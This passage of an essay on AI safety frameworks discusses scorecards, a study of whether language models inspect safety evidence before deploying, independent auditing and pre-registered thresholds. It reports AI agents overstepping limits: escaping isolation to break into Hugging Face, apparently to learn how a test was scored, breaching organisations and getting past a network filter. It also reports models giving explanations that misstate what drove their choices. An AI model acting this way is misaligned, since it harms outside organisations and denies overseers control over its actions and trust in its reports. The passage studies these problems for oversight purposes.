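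Researchers could test whether scorecards improve decisions by using older models whose abilities later became clear. They would give all assessors the early evidence on these models, with the model names hidden, and ask half to fill in a scorecard and half to write a memo. They would then count how often each group chose the safeguards that the later evidence supported. If the memo writers were right 60% of the time and the scorecard users 80%, about 80 independent decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The experiment would not show how well scorecards work for disasters that have never happened, but it would show whether they help people interpret weak evidence.

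A related question is whether language models look for evidence before they answer, which matters because they already act as raters in AgentStripes and as stand-ins for experts in the cyber risk models. Tafveez (2026) tested this in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, using 900 invented deployment decisions in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. In each case, a model could either inspect some safety evidence or deploy a system at once. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and stopping earned nothing. Inspecting usually deducted between 0 and 60 points.

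| Model | Inspected overall | As severity rose from negligible to high | As the chance of a problem rose from 10% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |

The models responded strongly to severity, although the points at stake were always the same. They responded much less to probability, which should have mattered more. Suppose that an undetected problem always causes a failure, and that inspection always reveals a problem in time. If the probability of a problem is *p*, deploying without inspection scores 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* on average, while inspecting first scores 100(1 − *p*) minus the deduction for inspection. Inspecting therefore scores higher on average when the deduction is less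 than 150*p*, which is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. The four deductions were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so a model that maximised its average score would inspect at only the two lowest when the probability was 10%, and at all four when it was 70%. Its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points, but the largest rise that Tafveez observed was 21 percentage points.

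In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so carried no penalty and created no further duties. With a 60-point penalty, the inspection rate fell to 18% for o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for Opus 4.8. A developer that has a model fill in its scorecard should therefore require the model to open the evidence and not penalize it for doing so. The scorecard should also record which files the model read.

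Once they had looked, the models were fairly reliable, correctly handling between 88% and 100% of the cases that called for a halt. They were weaker on the middle option, partial mitigation. Three of the four models usually justified choosing it by acknowledging the problem without describing anything that would solve it. Such an answer would pass a scorecard that checks only whether a safeguard exists. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels for these justifications were less reliable than the rest, so the exact shares are uncertain.

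### What real decisions can show

OpenAI had a safety framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, describes a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at understanding how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

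This incident is evidence that a framework can miss an important risk. A scorecard for release decisions could not have helped, because nobody was deciding on a release. But the incident does not show that OpenAI would have done as well without a framework. Without one, it might have had more incidents like this, or found the cause later. Comparing companies does not settle the question either, because nearly all the leading developers have frameworks, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Anthropic has one too, and it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

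In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This looks like a success, because a framework ought to lead a company to hold a model back when tests reveal a problem.

But other pressures also favored delaying the release. Earlier that month, a US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, and the company paused much of its work with its most capable models. A company with no framework might also have delayed the release under these conditions. Because OpenAI did not release the model as planned, nobody can observe what harm, if any, the delay prevented.

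Comparing incident rates would not help much either, because serious incidents are rare. If frameworks halved the share of releases that lead to a serious incident, from 4% to 2%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 releases with a framework and 1,100 without to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. They would also need to know that the two groups were otherwise alike, but careful companies are more likely both to adopt frameworks and to avoid incidents for other reasons.

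A single case can still show whether the scorecard changed anyone's mind. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider would want to see the passing score that OpenAI set before the tests, the results, and what the company's leaders planned to do before they saw the results. If they had planned to release the model and changed that plan because it missed the passing score, that would be fair evidence that the process affected the decision. In the Hugging Face case, investigators can work backward and ask which test led OpenAI to underestimate the model, and whether anyone had recorded how weak that test was.

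### Incentives

Everything so far assumes that people fill in the scorecard honestly. But if the hypothetical developer bears only a tenth of the harm, it gains from restricting the model only when the chance of danger is above 25%. If its staff privately put the chance at 10%, they can restrict the model at a loss to the company, or find reasons to write 2%. They can do the latter without lying, by stopping testing early or giving the benefit of the doubt on each close call.

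Outside assessors are the usual remedy, but a field experiment from India suggests that their honesty depends heavily on how they are chosen and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on 473 factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

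The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It does show that using an assessor from outside the company is not enough, because the ordinary auditors were outsiders too. AI developers mostly choose who tests their models and decide what those testers can see. The Indian arrangement could be applied to AI fairly directly. A public body could assign the testers, a levy on developers could fund their pay, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating a test is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a chimney, because the second team needs the same access to the model and enough time to test it properly.

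Developers can also change a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened commitments in their frameworks. The remedy is to set the criteria before anyone sees the results, and there is some evidence for this from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over those years, and the easy discoveries may already have been made. Still, the drop suggests that some of the earlier positive results came from researchers' freedom to choose the criterion afterwards.

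A threshold set in advance can be wrong, and a developer should be able to correct it. It could do so without losing much trust if, for the following year, it published what both the old and new thresholds would require for every model it assessed. Readers could then see whether the change had let through a model that would otherwise have needed stronger safeguards.

The remaining danger is that people complete the form instead of thinking, as some surgical teams in Ontario may have done. Having to publish reasons might prevent this if people know about the requirement before they decide. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements to others. People thought more self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they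 did not know. The audience also had to care about accuracy and about how they had reached their judgement. People who learned of the requirement only after committing themselves mostly looked for arguments that they had been right. An explanation written after the launch decision is likely to defend that decision in the same way. The invented developer would do better to write down, before its next test, which results would lead it to restrict the model, and to let outside critics read this before the results arrive.

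Published reasons can also be wrong about what influenced a decision. The models in Tafveez's study nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value. They often cited the probability of a problem, although it had little effect on their decisions. When the options were nearly balanced, the way the scenario presented the evidence could have a strong effect, but the models seldom mentioned it. Tafveez found this by changing one detail of a scenario at a time and checking whether the decision changed. A developer could test its own reviewers in the same way by giving two groups the same scorecard, telling one that the launch is planned for next week and giving the other no launch date. If the first group approved the model more often, the launch date would have influenced the decision, whatever reasons the reviewers gave.
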